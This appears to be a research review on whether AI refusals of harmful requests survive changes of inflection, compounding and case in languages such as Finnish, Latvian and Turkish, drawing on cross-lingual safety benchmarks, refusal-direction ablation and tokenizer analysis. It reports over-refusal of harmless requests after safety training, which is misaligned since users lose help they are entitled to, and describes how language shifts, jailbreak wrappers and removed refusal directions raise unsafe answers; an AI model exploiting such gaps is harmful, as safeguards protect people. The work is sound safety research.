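# Testing whether AI refusals hold across inflection, compounding and case in morphologically rich languages

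## Why word forms might matter for refusal

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Most of the examples that teach this behaviour are in English, where words change form very little and a noun has little more than a singular, a plural and a possessive. In Finnish, Turkish or Polish, the same noun takes many endings, and German joins short words into long ones. The same request can therefore be written with many different word forms, and a model that refuses one version may or may not refuse the others.

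A harmless request shows what this looks like. A Finnish speaker who wants to know how to paint a house (*talo*) could write any of these:

- *Miten maalaan talon?* "How do I paint a house?"
- *Miten talo maalataan?* "How does one paint a house?"
- *Miten taloja maalataan?* "How does one paint houses?"
- *Anna ohjeet talon maalaamiseen.* "Give me instructions for painting a house."

The same answer would work for all four, but the noun appears as *talon*, *talo* and *taloja*, and the verb as *maalaan*, *maalataan* and *maalaamiseen*. If the model should refuse the request, the words that make it harmful would be the ones that change form. Suppose the model refused the base form 95 times in 100 and a changed form with the same meaning 80 times in 100. The form gap is the difference between these rates, 15 percentage points.

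No published study seems to have directly measured whether word forms affect refusal by keeping a harmful request fixed in a morphologically rich language and varying only its endings, compounds or cases. The reasons to expect or doubt an effect come from how refusal training works, how these languages work, and experiments on related questions.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model first learns to continue text, from a very large body of it. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, and among these they mix harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the usual objective as a weighted sum, which training makes as small as possible:

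$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful prompt and $y_r$ is the refusal that should follow it, while $x_b$ is a benign prompt and $y_a$ is a helpful answer. The penalty $\ell$ is large when the model gives the target response a low probability. The weight given to refusals is $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ favours safety but may make the model less useful.

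Every $x$ in this sum is a particular string of text. If the training set contains a harmful prompt with its key noun in one case but not in another, no term in the sum covers the missing version. The model then has to generalise to refuse it, and models can generalise very well. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that refusal pairs making up about 5% of the training examples are often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. This is encouraging for new prompts, but it doesn't show how the remaining failures are distributed across word forms.

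The next stage, preference training, uses comparisons between outputs. In the older method, which *RISA* (2026) describes, people rank several outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization, now common, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. For a harmful prompt, the better response would be a refusal.

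*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, gives actual proportions. The fine-tuning mix for the smaller reasoning model has about 2.27 million prompts, of which 89,642, or 4%, come from three safety datasets. The preference data contain 11,881 safety prompts. One of the three fine-tuning safety datasets is WildGuardMix, whose training part has 86,759 items, according to *WildGuard* (2024). These include direct and adversarial requests, both harmful and benign, with refusals and compliant answers. Olmo's multilingual prompts come from another collection, included for chat and basic multilingual ability. The model therefore learns to refuse mainly from one set of examples and to handle other languages mainly from another, and has to combine the two by itself.

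In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag name four obstacles to collecting refusals in every language. Native speakers willing to do such sensitive work are costly and slow to recruit. Human testers produce the best material but seldom cover smaller languages at scale. Machine translation misses the local context that makes some requests harmful, and a well-aligned model is liable to refuse when asked to translate a harmful prompt. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also finds public multilingual refusal data lacking, and Yong, Ermis and colleagues found a similar gap in the research literature in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025).

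### Endings, compounds and word order

Inflection changes a word's form for tense, number, case, person and the like while it remains the same word. The full set of a word's inflected forms is its paradigm. Linguists call a language morphologically rich when it expresses much of its grammar by changing word forms in this way. Case is the marking on a noun that shows its role in the sentence, and it often does the work of an English preposition. Finnish has about fifteen cases. Six of them, for *talo*:

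| Form | Case | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *talo* | nominative | house (the base form) |
| *talon* | genitive | of the house |
| *taloa* | partitive | house, as the object of an unfinished action |
| *talossa* | inessive | in the house |
| *talosta* | elative | out of the house |
| *taloon* | illative | into the house |

Plural and possessive endings multiply these forms. For example, *talostani* means "out of my house". *Talo* is an easy word because its stem stays the same, but *vesi* (water) becomes *veden* (of the water), *vettä* (some water) and *veteen* (into the water). These four forms share only their first two letters.

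Finnish is largely agglutinative, which means it adds endings in sequence, each with its own function. Turkish does this very regularly. *Ev* (house) becomes *evler* (houses), *evlerimiz* (our houses) and *evlerimizden* (from our houses), and the last form divides into *ev-ler-imiz-den*, "house-plural-our-from". Fusional languages such as Polish combine several meanings in one ending. In *książkę*, a form of *książka* (book), the single vowel *-ę* marks the noun as singular and as the object of the verb, and it cannot be split into a part for each meaning.

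In agglutinative languages, a word can have a huge number of forms, most of them rare. Durrett points out in the university lecture slides *Multilinguality Wrapup, LLM Safety* that news text contains only a few of the possible forms. A model's training data may include a word's base form very many times and some of its case forms hardly ever.

Compounding builds one word from two or more words, often without a space. The German *Haustürschlüssel* (front-door key) joins *Haus* (house), *Tür* (door) and *Schlüssel* (key). A speaker can also use a phrase instead, *der Schlüssel für die Haustür* ("the key for the front door"). Speakers make up new compounds freely, so no dictionary or training set contains them all.

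Rich inflection also allows freer word order. *Anna czyta książkę* and *Książkę czyta Anna* both mean that Anna is reading a book. The ending on *książkę* marks the book as the thing being read in either position, and the reversed order mostly shifts the emphasis onto Anna. English uses word order to show who is reading what, so swapping the two nouns would change the meaning.

There is some evidence that language models rely less on word order in languages with richer morphology. Ghosh, Vashishth and colleagues (2024), in *A Morphology-Based Investigation of Positional Encodings*, removed the signal that marks each token's position from BERT models (an older, smaller kind of language model), each trained on a single language. Across 22 languages, performance fell most in Chinese and Vietnamese, which have little or no inflection, and considerably less in Hungarian, Finnish and Turkish. The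 correlation between morphological complexity and the size of the drop ranged from −0.49 for recognising paraphrases to −0.88 for parsing sentence structure. These models don't chat or refuse requests, but if a model of Finnish relies less on position, it presumably relies more on the words themselves, including their endings, so changing an ending alters something the model depends on.

### What the model receives

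A language model processes text as units called tokens. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these units using a fixed vocabulary, which its makers derive from the statistics of a large text collection. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. A tokenizer might keep *talo* whole, cut *talossa* into *talo* and *ssa*, and break *evlerimizden* at places that don't match its grammatical parts, *ev-ler-imiz-den*. Each token is then converted to a list of numbers, which the model uses in its computations. The model treats *talo* and *taloon* as related only to the extent that it has learned the connection in training.

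According to Durrett's slides, translation systems built on word pieces handle rich morphology well, given enough data, and today's large models write fluent Finnish and Turkish. Unfamiliar tokens are still a plausible cause of a gap in refusals between word forms, but their presence doesn't prove that such a gap exists. They are most plausible as a cause where the form is rare, the language is small or the model is weak.

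### Same request or a different one

A form gap is a fault only if both forms express the same request, and endings carry meaning. The Finnish sentence *Opin suomea lukemalla* means "I learn Finnish by reading", but changing *lukemalla* to *lukematta* makes it "I learn Finnish without reading". A model that treated such a pair alike would be making a mistake. The same applies to *taloon* ("into the house") and *talosta* ("out of the house"). In general, swapping one case for another without changing the rest of the sentence produces a new request or an ungrammatical one.

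To change a noun's case without changing the meaning, the writer has to change the construction around it. In the four questions about painting, for example, the object of *maalaan* takes *-n*, while the object of *maalataan* stays in its base form. Turning a compound into a phrase also keeps the request intact, and reordering a Polish sentence changes only its emphasis.

Many changes fall in between. *Join veden* means "I drank all the water", and *join vettä* means "I drank some water". Such a difference will rarely decide whether a request is harmful. A change of tense can matter much more, since it may turn a request for instructions into a question about history, which could call for a different response. A tester has to judge these changes case by case, preferably with a native speaker.

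The construction has to change along with the ending, so it is hard to separate the effect of inflection from that of rewording. Neuwinger and colleagues translated harmful prompts into dozens of languages and made two paraphrases of each translation. With prompts derived from WildGuardMix, the paraphrases drew unsafe answers more often than the main translation from all seven models compared, by up to 3.7 percentage points. This pattern did not appear with prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They suggest that a paraphrase mostly restates a HarmBench prompt, which is a single direct request, but alters the framing that many WildGuardMix prompts put around the request. If that is right, a purely grammatical change to a plain request may have little effect, at least in models that know the language well.

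### Three ways a refusal could fail

Suppose the meaning is the same, the model refuses the base form, and it answers the changed one. Something went wrong at one of three points. ("Understand" and "register" are shorthand here for what information the model can use, whatever one thinks about machine minds.)

**Comprehension failure** occurs when the model does not understand the changed word. It may guess, answer some other question or produce nonsense. This is the least dangerous outcome, since a model that does not understand a request can hardly give competent help with it, but it makes the measurements much harder to interpret. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models in several languages and separately tested whether they could identify the goal of a text. Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the goals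 in English and between 10.0% and 48.4% across four lower-resource languages. Their harmful answers also fell, from 64.3% to 52.7%, with no rise in refusals. In a check of 200 harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi from the same models, only 40.0% were genuine refusals; in 51.5% the model had deflected because of the language or failed to produce a proper answer. In larger models, refusal remained the largest category in every language, so comprehension failure is a weaker explanation for them.

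In a **recognition failure**, the model understands the request well enough to help but does not detect that it is harmful. Something like this happens between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that harmful and harmless prompts often produce poorly separated internal states outside English. It is unknown whether changing the form of a Finnish or Turkish word also makes these states less distinct. Recognition failure would be the most worrying result because the model would help competently and without any warning.

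In an **execution failure**, the model internally represents a request as harmful but helps anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in a model's internal activations that tracks harmfulness and a different one that triggers refusal. Some jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusal) weaken the refusal signal without changing the model's internal representation of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports the same separation in a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering. The link between harm and refusal varied across four models in that study. Refusal depended on harm in two and followed broader moral content in another, while the link was unclear in the last.

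The best multilingual evidence for execution failure comes from *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026), which studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and major Indian languages. In the model's middle layers, the direction for harm was nearly the same in English as in five Indian languages (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical). The model computed the refusal later, along a different direction. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm signal at every step of writing, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering and 4% of harmless ones, so it had evidently registered something about the harmful requests that did not show in its answers. Two of the five languages, Tamil and Malayalam, are agglutinative, but the experiment did not vary word forms within a language.

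The answers alone can partly distinguish these failures. For models that take images as well as text, *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) scores each response separately on whether it shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withholds help. An answer that names the danger and then assists suggests execution failure. An answer that shows no awareness could come from either of the other two failures, and telling them apart requires a comprehension check or an examination of the model's internals. The scoring also identifies what the paper calls blind refusal, in which the model declines without showing awareness of the hazard. A model might refuse a rare case form merely because the text looks strange, and a simple count of refusals would record that as a success.

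## How far refusal learned in English reaches inflected languages

Without a direct test of word forms, the nearest evidence comes from benchmarks that put harmful requests to a model in many languages. These benchmarks compare Finnish with English, whereas a form gap is the difference between a model's responses to two versions of a request within Finnish. Almost everything changes between Finnish and English, including the vocabulary, the amount of text from which the model learned the language, the number of safety examples, the local references and the grammar. The benchmarks are still the place to start, because they show how a model responds to a language in its ordinary forms. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to a third of Latvian prompts with unusual endings. The endings are probably responsible if the model nearly always refuses harmful requests in ordinary Latvian, but not if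 it gives unsafe answers just as often there.

The effect of how much text a language has is especially hard to separate from the effect of its grammar. In 2024, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange translated prompts into all 24 official EU languages and used logistic regression to relate jailbreak success to how well resourced each language is. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* recounts that jailbreaks of GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 tended to succeed more often in low-resource languages. But Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Slovenian are among both the EU's smaller languages and its most inflected, so a high success rate in them could be due to limited text or to inflection. Languages that break this pattern are more useful for telling the two apart, such as Polish and Russian, which are richly inflected and have a great deal of text, or Danish and Yoruba, which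 have little inflection and less text.

### Twelve European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani built the RefusEU benchmark for *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They had language models write harmful questions directly in each of twelve languages, combining 14 kinds of harm with 10 styles, such as role play, slang or deliberate misspelling. They kept a question only if two guard classifiers (separate models that label text as safe or unsafe) both labeled it harmful. The test set has 1,400 questions per language, 100 for each kind of harm. The same two classifiers label the answers, and GPT-4o-mini decides the label when they disagree.

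The table gives unsafe-answer rates, in percent, for the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models of Llama 3.1, an open model family that Meta released in 2024. The "refusal removed" columns are for versions from which other developers had deleted the refusal direction. They estimate this direction as the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones.

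| Language | 8B | 8B, refusal removed | 70B | 70B, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 74.71 | 3.29 | 81.14 |
| German | 0.65 | 26.18 | 0.36 | 49.80 |
| French | 1.55 | 49.71 | 0.93 | 55.05 |
| Italian | 2.85 | 64.32 | 2.29 | 66.70 |
| Spanish | 2.90 | 73.46 | 1.00 | 76.20 |
| Portuguese | 3.55 | 70.21 | 1.79 | 74.15 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 78.96 | 3.29 | 88.93 |
| Slovak | 12.15 | 62.14 | 2.43 | 72.14 |
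| Czech | 12.95 | 58.79 | 2.79 | 70.07 |
| Lithuanian | 15.40 | 41.93 | 4.93 | 50.43 |
| Slovenian | 33.65 | 58.21 | 7.43 | 73.29 |
| Latvian | 34.55 | 53.89 | 5.64 | 57.29 |

In the 8B column, the six western European languages are below 4%, while five of the six Slavic and Baltic languages, whose nouns take about six or seven cases, are between 12% and 35%. This difference at first appears to be related to morphology.

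Inflection doesn't easily explain the difference between model sizes. Both models processed the same Slovenian and Latvian endings, yet the rate fell from 33.65% in the 8B model to 7.43% in the 70B model for Slovenian, and from 34.55% to 5.64% for Latvian. If inflection made harmful requests hard to recognise, the 70B model largely overcame that difficulty. Inflection also doesn't easily explain why the 8B model's rate was more than twice as high in Latvian as in Lithuanian, since the two languages are each other's closest living relatives and have similar case systems.

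Polish has seven cases, yet its rate was 2.25%, below Italian and Spanish. It has about 40 million speakers, against roughly two million each for Slovenian and Latvian, so we would expect a low Polish rate if the amount of text mattered more than the endings. But the Polish figure is uncertain. A later table in the same paper, which compares released models, gives 13.21% for Polish and 29.54% for Slovenian, with the same model and the same test. Both tables give an average of 18.49% for the six lower-resource languages, which matches only the first set of figures. However, the same model's Polish rate on RTP-LX, a separate toxicity benchmark, was 7.73%, closer to Latvian (10.04%) than to English (2.31%). The small model is therefore probably less safe in Polish than 2.25% suggests. The comparison with Slovenian still holds, though less strongly. Polish had the lower rate in all seven released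 models that Krasnodębska and colleagues compared, including Qwen2.5 7B, at 5.21% against 23.36%.

Llama 3.1's language support is a simpler possible explanation for the split. Meta lists eight supported languages for the model, including all six western languages in the table but none of the Slavic or Baltic ones.

All this counts against morphology as the sole cause, though it could still contribute. Endings might cause trouble only where a model has seen too little of a language to learn them. More text or a larger model would then fix the problem, even though the problem comes from grammar.

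Two features of the benchmark also limit comparisons between its languages. The questions are not translations of one another, so some languages may have harder ones. Languages also differ in how often their questions use the intended style. In a manual check of 100 items per language, the reviewer found it in 61 of the Polish items and 88 of the Latvian ones. If styles such as role play make refusal harder, this difference made the Latvian test harder than the Polish one, regardless of the language itself.

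The other is that a low unsafe-answer rate need not come from refusal. Even with refusal removed, the 8B model gave unsafe answers to only 26.18% of the German questions. One can correct for this roughly by asking what share of the possible unsafe answers refusal prevents:

$$\text{share prevented} = 1 - \frac{\text{rate in the released model}}{\text{rate with refusal removed}}$$

By this estimate, refusal prevented 99% of the unsafe answers the 8B model would otherwise have given in English, 63% in Lithuanian, 42% in Slovenian and 36% in Latvian. For the 70B model, the figures are 96% in English and about 90% in each of the other three languages. The correction is crude, because the developers who removed refusal may have changed other things too, but the main pattern remains after applying it.

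### Training refusal back in

Krasnodębska and colleagues then took the two models with refusal removed and taught them to refuse again, using direct preference optimization on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. They used four mixes of languages. The rates below are again in percent, and "lower-resource" covers the six Slavic and Baltic languages.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, all languages | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, all languages | 70B, lower-resource |
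|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 languages, balanced | 34,668 | 3.52 | 5.98 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Six western languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | 3.85 | 2.89 | 5.18 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 3.29 | 5.12 | 9.06 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.89 | 2.01 | 2.86 |

In the 70B model, balanced training did better than English-only training, as one would expect, with an average rate of 0.47% against 5.12%. In the 8B model, English-only training did better, with 2.52% against 3.52%, even though it used a twelfth of the data and included no inflected language.

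Much of the explanation may be that the 8B model stopped working properly in these languages. After English-only training, it answered in the language of the prompt only 47.3% of the time across the six lower-resource languages, and only 23.4% of the time in Slovak. After balanced training, the average was 70.3%. The 70B model almost always answered in the prompt's language. A judge model also scored the correctness of the 8B model's answers in these languages from 1 to 5 on a small set of harmless tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. The average was 2.05 before the training, 1.71 after balanced training and 1.14 after English-only training. A model that scores this low may give few unsafe answers partly because it doesn't understand the prompts.

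A model that switches to English to refuse has still refused, so the switch is not a safety failure in itself. But RefusEU has no harmless questions to show whether the model also declines those. Every preferred answer in its training data is a refusal, so the data gives a model no examples of when to help. Neuwinger and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, to test a public Llama 3.1 8B model trained on RefusEU. On average, it gave unsafe answers to 0.0% of the prompts outside English, against 3.3% for the ordinary release, although eight of the nine languages are absent from RefusEU. The low rate could reflect excellent transfer across languages, or the model could be refusing regardless of the question.

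The 70B model gives clearer evidence of how far English training reaches because it kept answering in the right language. After English-only training, its rate was 2.12% in Polish and 19.80% in Slovenian, so refusal learned in English carried over almost completely to one heavily inflected Slavic language but only partly to another. Adding the five other western languages lowered these rates to 0.10% and 11.14%, and the balanced mix gave 0.55% and 1.47%. Examples in Slovenian or its relatives therefore helped Slovenian a great deal, but these runs can't separate the effects of endings, vocabulary and additional training.

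Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Training on French, which has no noun cases, protected Slovenian better than training on another Slavic language, the opposite of what would be expected if shared grammar carried refusal across. The Slovenian rate was 1.38% after training on French, 2.09% after English, 3.57% after Polish, 6.07% after Czech and 17.14% after Slovak. The French result calls for caution because that model answered Slovenian questions in Slovenian only 3.4% of the time. Training on Latvian left a rate of 35.00% in English and 18.04% in Lithuanian, Latvian's closest relative. The paper finds similar results for some related pairs, such as Polish and Czech, but the choice of training language seems to have mattered more than how closely the languages are related.

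### The same requests in sixty languages

A fairer comparison puts the same requests in every language. Neuwinger and colleagues did this with MSafeTemp, a dataset built from templates. A model takes an English request and replaces the words that make it harmful with a labelled slot. To illustrate with a harmless request, "How do I repair a bicycle?" would become "How do I repair a [vehicle]?" The model can translate this template without refusing. It then fills the slot in the target language, where the filler may need the right case ending. Other fillers produce a harmless request with the same grammar and nearly the same wording. A third version uses local organisations, places or events. A judge model from a different family checks the results.

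The evaluation set starts from 200 HarmBench requests and covers 60 languages. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open safety classifier from OpenAI, scored the answers. The first three columns of the table give the percentage of answers that were unsafe. The last two give over-refusal, the percentage of harmless counterparts to those requests that the model refused.

| Model | Original English | English template | Translations | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, all languages |
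|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 15.2 | 5.3 |

Olmo has the large gap that people worried about English-centred training would expect, yet it would have scored perfectly on an English-only test. Qwen3.5 has practically no gap, and its rate was no higher than 1.2% in any of the 59 other languages, which include Finnish, Hungarian, Turkish and Basque. Rich morphology evidently doesn't stop a model with the right training, whatever that was, from refusing plain requests.

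Llama 3.3 has a gap in the other direction. This is partly because the templates lowered its English rate from 13.0% to 8.0% before any translation. The 13.0% figure also comes from only 200 requests, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5% to 18.0%. On a second set of requests, from WildGuardMix, Llama's gap nearly vanished (6.7% in English, 5.6% translated) and Gemma's reversed (0.8% in English, 3.2% translated). The direction of a small cross-lingual gap can therefore depend on which requests are used.

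The harmless twins help explain the two large gaps. Outside English, Olmo refused fewer requests of both kinds. In Hungarian it gave unsafe answers to 21.9% of the harmful requests and refused only 0.5% of the harmless ones. Llama refused more of both kinds, including 27.8% of the harmless requests in Dutch. The gaps therefore seem to come at least partly from changes in how readily each model refuses, and not only from failures to recognise harm. The over-refusal rates may be too high, because human raters agreed with the "harmless" label on only 65% of the twins they saw.

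With sixty languages it is possible to look at the exceptions. The rates below are for translated requests, in percent.

| Language | Inflection | Olmo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | rich | 5.7 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Polish | rich | 12.5 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Turkish | rich | 14.1 | 11.5 | 0.1 |
| Finnish | rich | 16.6 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| Hungarian | rich | 21.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
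| Latvian | rich | 23.8 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Chinese | little or none | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Vietnamese | little or none | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Danish | little | 11.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Thai | little or none | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Yoruba | little | 16.8 | 16.0 | 0.7 |

Olmo was safer in Russian than in Vietnamese or Thai, and about as unsafe in Yoruba, which has no case endings, as in Finnish. This ordering fits the amount of text in each language better than it fits their grammar. Finnish and Hungarian are related, agglutinative and equally rich in cases, but Olmo did worse in Hungarian and Llama did much worse in Finnish. If grammar were the main cause, both models should do worse in the same language.

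Danish and Finnish give the best hint in the other direction. Each has between five and six million speakers, in rich countries with plenty of text online, yet Olmo did 5.2 percentage points worse in Finnish than in Danish, and Llama did 7.8 points worse. Morphology could be the reason, but Danish is also closely related to English and shares a lot of vocabulary with it, which alone might make it easier for refusal to carry over.

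Translation quality is another possible cause of gaps, since awkward wording may confuse a model or hide a prompt's intent. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety specialists who were native or fluent speakers to rate the naturalness of prompts in 11 languages, and the average was 4.43 out of 5. Greek (3.38) and French (3.64) scored lowest. Olmo's unsafe-answer rate was 24.4% in Greek but 2.4% in French, so awkward wording does not predict its failures in any simple way. This evidence is thin, because each of these languages had only one rater and Finnish, Turkish, Hungarian and Polish had none.

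In twelve languages, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic fillers with culturally local ones, otherwise changing only the grammatical agreement this required. The rate at which requests got past the model's refusals went from 11.2% to 13.1% for Apertus 8B and from 14.0% to 13.3% for Olmo. The rates barely moved, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with one kind of filler also succeeded with the other. When the generator could also reword the sentence around the local name, the rates rose by only about one more point, to 13.9% and 14.4%. Like the paraphrases of plain requests, these results suggest that endings have a small average effect, though an average can hide individual requests that flip in either direction.

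The judge's labels also add some uncertainty. Neuwinger and colleagues compared them with those of Llama Guard 4, another safety classifier, on a sample of answers from Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and their retrained versions. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.53 in English and 0.31 in low-resource languages. A gap of a few points between English and Latvian could therefore come from the scoring. Olmo's gap of 13.7 points is harder to attribute to scoring, especially since the same judge flagged almost nothing in Qwen3.5's answers.

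### Languages absent from the safety training

MSafeTemp also includes a training set of harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned three released models on this set mixed with general instruction data, then applied preference training using the models' own answers. Sixteen of the evaluation languages never appeared in the safety data. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers to translated HarmBench requests before and after the training.

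| Languages | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 in the training data (average) | 10.2 → 1.1 | 24.3 → 2.8 | 16.0 → 2.0 |
| 16 not in it (average) | 11.0 → 2.3 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 16.0 → 2.1 |
| Basque (not in it) | 13.7 → 1.7 | 15.0 → 4.0 | 29.2 → 1.5 |
| Armenian (not in it) | 12.2 → 1.1 | 5.4 → 4.3 | 8.3 → 2.3 |
| Zulu (not in it) | 12.4 → 9.7 | 16.7 → 3.2 | 26.9 → 6.4 |

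The Basque row is the most informative. Basque has more than a dozen cases and no living relatives, so the Finnish, Turkish and Hungarian examples in the training data could share hardly any endings or words with it. But the three models still refused far more in Basque, so they must have been relying on what they had learned about the meaning of Basque words during earlier training. This makes it less likely that a model fails on a case form merely because no safety example contained it. If refusal can transfer to a whole vocabulary missing from the safety data, it can presumably transfer from *talo* to *talossa*. We don't yet know whether it reaches forms so rare that the model has barely learned them, and the weaker result for Zulu in Apertus shows that transfer has limits.

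Olmo's rate of harmful answers in Amharic, a richly inflected language, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was in the training data. One possible reason is that the original model knew too little Amharic to give usable harmful answers and the new training made it more fluent, but the published results don't show whether this is correct.

The training also made Olmo refuse more harmless requests. Its over-refusal rate, averaged over all languages, rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after fine-tuning and fell only to 19.8% after preference training, while in English it stayed at about 10% throughout. Part of Olmo's gain outside English therefore comes from refusing more requests of any kind. Llama did better, going from 4.5% to 14.1% and back to 5.3%, and Apertus ended with less over-refusal than at the start, so blanket refusal cannot explain the lower unsafe-answer rates of at least these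 two models. All three models lost some ability in mathematics.

### When Korean wording lowers the risk

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) mostly found that Korean requests drew less harmful help than English ones. If rich morphology were enough to weaken refusal, Korean requests should have drawn more, because Korean attaches particles to nouns to mark their role and strings of endings to verbs. The requests concerned national security and public safety. To separate language from setting, the study used each request in both English and Korean, and in each language once with American and once with South Korean institutions and details. Experts wrote a scoring checklist for each prompt, and three judge models applied it.

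Across 14 models, Korean wording lowered the risk scores, and the effect of language was about 2.65 times that of setting. In some models, a South Korean setting weakened the protective effect of the Korean language. A benchmark that only translates would have missed this because the setting stays the same.

Most of the prompts came in jailbreak wrappers, text placed around the request. When Lee and colleagues removed the wrappers and asked directly, Korean wording still lowered the risk slightly in the closed models, but in the open models it now raised the risk. They interpret this as a sign that part of Korean's apparent safety came from how specialised the prompts were. A wrapper that works well in English may work less well in Korean.

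The MSafeTemp figures, which come from plain requests to open models, fit that reversal. Olmo's unsafe-answer rate was 15.4% in Korean and 0.2% for the English templates, while Llama 3.3's was 11.0% and 8.0%. The direction of a language effect can therefore depend on the wrapper around the request, even when the language stays the same. This suggests measuring plain requests first when testing word forms, because a changed ending might otherwise appear to restore refusal when it has only stopped the wrapper from working.

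### Kazakh questions that deserve an answer

Prompts written by native speakers avoid the problems of translation. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,717 such prompts in Kazakh, a Turkic language that adds endings much as Turkish does. The prompts are short, written in the style of a child or teenager, and cover eleven categories, including self-harm, violence and health. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused 28.2% of a sample of 1,001.

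Many of the prompts are harmless or ask for help, so this result does not mean a failure rate of 71.8%. The examples in the paper include "Is it normal to feel dizzy when standing up?", a question about what extremism is, and a child asking what to do when somebody requests intimate pictures. A good model should answer all of these. The low refusal rates for family problems (5.5%) and school pressure (8.8%) are probably mostly correct behaviour, as Zaghouani and colleagues partly acknowledge, and the 50.5% rate for health might even be too high.

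The counting method makes the figure even less reliable. A program searched each answer for typical refusal phrases in Kazakh, Russian and English, and the definition of refusal included safety warnings and referrals to support services. The program could therefore count an answer that explained dizziness and recommended a doctor as a refusal, or a polite refusal in idiomatic Kazakh as compliance.

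The 28.2% also does not show a gap between Kazakh and English, although the paper presents it as evidence of gaps that English-only tests miss. Zaghouani and colleagues translated every prompt into English but reported no run on the translations, and GPT-4o might have refused the same 28.2% in English. Running both versions would measure the difference between the languages, and labelling each prompt by whether a model should answer it would show which refusals were right. But this would still only compare Kazakh with English. Testing the effect of Kazakh endings would require a second Kazakh version of each prompt.

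## Measuring how a tokenizer cuts inflected words

Before comparing a model's responses to two forms of a word, a tester can check how the tokenizer splits each form. The check involves no harmful text and needs only the tokenizer, which developers of open models publish along with the model. One form might be a single token, while the other is split into four. It is much harder to establish whether this difference affects the model's behaviour.

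### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current models use byte-pair encoding or a variant of it, as Chiu (2026) notes in *TokLens*, a comparison of 24 tokenizers. The method starts from single characters or, in many recent tokenizers, from bytes, the units computers use to store characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance, between about 32,000 and 256,000 tokens in Chiu's comparison.

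Suppose the training text contains only four Finnish words: *on* ("is") 12 times, *talo* ("house") 10 times, *talon* ("of the house") 6 times and *talossa* ("in the house") once. The letters *o* and *n* are neighbours 18 times, more than any other pair, so the method joins them first. Five merges go like this:

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | *talo* | *talon* | *talossa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
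| start | | | t · a · l · o | t · a · l · o · n | t · a · l · o · s · s · a |
| 1 | o + n | 18 | t · a · l · o | t · a · l · on | t · a · l · o · s · s · a |
| 2 | t + a | 17 | ta · l · o | ta · l · on | ta · l · o · s · s · a |
| 3 | ta + l | 17 | tal · o | tal · on | tal · o · s · s · a |
| 4 | tal + o | 11 | talo | tal · on | talo · s · s · a |
| 5 | tal + on | 6 | talo | talon | talo · s · s · a |

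Before the second merge, *t a* and *a l* tie at 17, and this example breaks the tie by merging the leftmost pair. If the developers stop at this point, the two frequent forms are single tokens and the rare one is split into four, because no pair inside its ending occurred more than once. In real Finnish text, *ssa* is common enough to become a token. The whole word *talossa* may not be, since the vocabulary has limited space and must also hold strings from every other language the model covers.

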